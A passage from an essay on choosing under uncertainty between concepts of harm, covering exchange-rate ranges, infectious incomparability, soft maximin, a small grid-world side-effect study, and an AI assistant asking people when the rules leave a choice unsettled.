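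The choice depends on the credences as much as on the rates. If the agent's credence in the counterfactual concept is 60% instead of 50%, the threshold falls to 1.33, and even the range from 1 to 1.5 no longer settles the choice.

Dominance could not rank any of the six pairs of conversation tasks, but a rough comparison between measures can rank most of them. Suppose the agent has equal credence in the five measures and starts from the study's 0–1 scale, but allows that a unit on one measure may be worth up to four times as much as a unit on another. By our calculation, Charity and Nutrition then both come out as less deceptive than House Showing and Deal or No Deal at every permitted set of exchange rates, which settles four of the six pairs. If the ratio is at most 1.7, Charity is also less deceptive than Nutrition. Ranking House Showing against Deal or No Deal requires a ratio below 1.2.

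Pivato argues that people already make rough comparisons like this between one another. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his are dying in a concentration camp, Zara is better off on any account of wellbeing. If their circumstances are similar, there may be no answer, and Pivato doesn't think a theory should have to give one. Many public decisions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief, need only rough comparisons. As further evidence, Pivato notes that people compare their present selves with past and future ones, as when someone says they enjoy the piano more than they did as a teenager. People who have changed their minds about what counts as harm might be able to compare their old and new views in a similar way, although Ursula's case shows that they may find two ways to do it.

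The range must be limited by some form of normalisation or judgement, because otherwise even a barely credible concept can prevent a conclusion. MacAskill and colleagues consider someone who is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism, has 0.01% credence in a view on which benefits to different people can never be compared, and can either save a hundred lives or prevent a stranger's headache. One way of filling in the numbers on the second view makes the headache a trillion times as important as the lives, so if every way counts, neither option is better overall. They call this *infectious incomparability*. They propose rescaling each completed version of the view to the same variance as utilitarianism, which always makes saving the lives the better option.

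An agent that may choose freely within a range can also end up with a dominated option. With a range from 1 to 3, a hospital might switch from Treatment 2 to no treatment, and later from no treatment to a drug with scores of 0.11 and 0.21. The rule permits each switch, but the hospital ends up with a drug that is slightly worse than Treatment 2 on both concepts. The hospital can avoid this by following Gustafsson's advice to pick any rate in the range and keep to it.

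### Soft maximin

Another approach softens the worst-case rule by giving the worst score the most influence while still counting the others. A *soft maximin* function transforms each score and then adds the results. In one version, a gain of x counts as ln(x + 1), so each further gain matters less, and a loss of x counts as 1 − eˣ, so each further loss matters more.

For our two options, this version of soft maximin gives −0.49 for no treatment and −0.33 for Treatment 2, so the doctor treats. If we multiply the counterfactual scores by k, the choice reverses at about k = 2.4, between the thresholds of 2 for averaging and 4 for the worst-case rule. But if we first multiply all the scores on both concepts by ten, it reverses at about k = 3.9. Rescaling both concepts by the same factor doesn't affect averaging or the worst-case rule, but it moves the threshold for soft maximin from near the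 averaging threshold to near the worst-case one. Soft maximin therefore needs more information about the scale than either of the other rules.

Researchers tested this function in 2022 on simple learning agents in four small grid worlds, including one where an agent delivered bottles and could drop them on the way. Each world had one score for doing the task and another for side effects. The researchers compared the soft function with a rule that first put a hard limit on side effects. They expected the soft function to perform better when the scores were rescaled, so they multiplied the side-effect score by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100 in each world, for 16 tests. During learning, the soft function did better in five tests and worse in two, and it performed poorly when the multiplier was 100. In a world where the agent pushed a box, both rules were very sensitive to scale.

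At the original scale, the soft function did better on the bottles task. The agent with the hard limit sometimes stalled because, while it was still exploring at random, every way of finishing the task was too likely to break the limit. These were tiny worlds with hand-written scores, and they show only that a smoothed rule still depends on its units.

### Asking a person

When a range of exchange rates between concepts of harm doesn't rule out either of two options, the agent can ask someone which concept's difference in harm between the options is more serious. Answering doesn't require an exact exchange rate.

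The value of that answer depends on how much the options could differ in harm. Suppose the agent thinks every rate from 1 to 3 is equally likely. Without an answer, the options have the same expected harm. If the agent gives Treatment 2 without asking, it will choose the more harmful option whenever the rate is above 2. The extra harm could be as much as 0.05 per patient, and it averages 0.0125 across all rates from 1 to 3. In units of causal harm, that average is 1.25 deaths per hundred patients. Asking is worthwhile if the wait would cause less harm than that.

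Waiting is also an action, and whether it counts as harm can depend on the concept. With no treatment as the default, a patient who dies of the disease while the doctor waits for an answer adds nothing to the counterfactual score but may add to the causal one. An agent that treats asking as harmless is therefore in effect using the counterfactual concept. The firefighting robot has about five minutes, so an agent facing decisions like that has to ask its questions in advance. It can then apply one answer to many later cases at the same rate, which also protects it from the trap Gustafsson describes.

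*Accounting for Context* sketches a conversation in which an AI assistant suggests holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote to a user called Sally. She asks about their carbon footprints and leans towards Malaga. The assistant reminds her that she has previously prioritised good-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. Sally replies that she will hardly be in the hotel, so sustainability matters more this time, and the assistant stores this for later. Its forecasts and memory help her work out what she thinks, instead of merely recording a preference she already had.

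The same help could steer her, because an assistant that chooses which past decisions to mention has some control over her answer, much as whoever supplies an agent's options has some control over a normalised scale. A doctor or an ethics board may also be no surer than the machine whether an allergic patient's death is worse if the counterfactual concept is right. Asking is still the better response when the decision belongs to the person who answers, as a patient's treatment usually does. The patient can then decide whether to take the drug or leave the disease untreated without settling what harm is.
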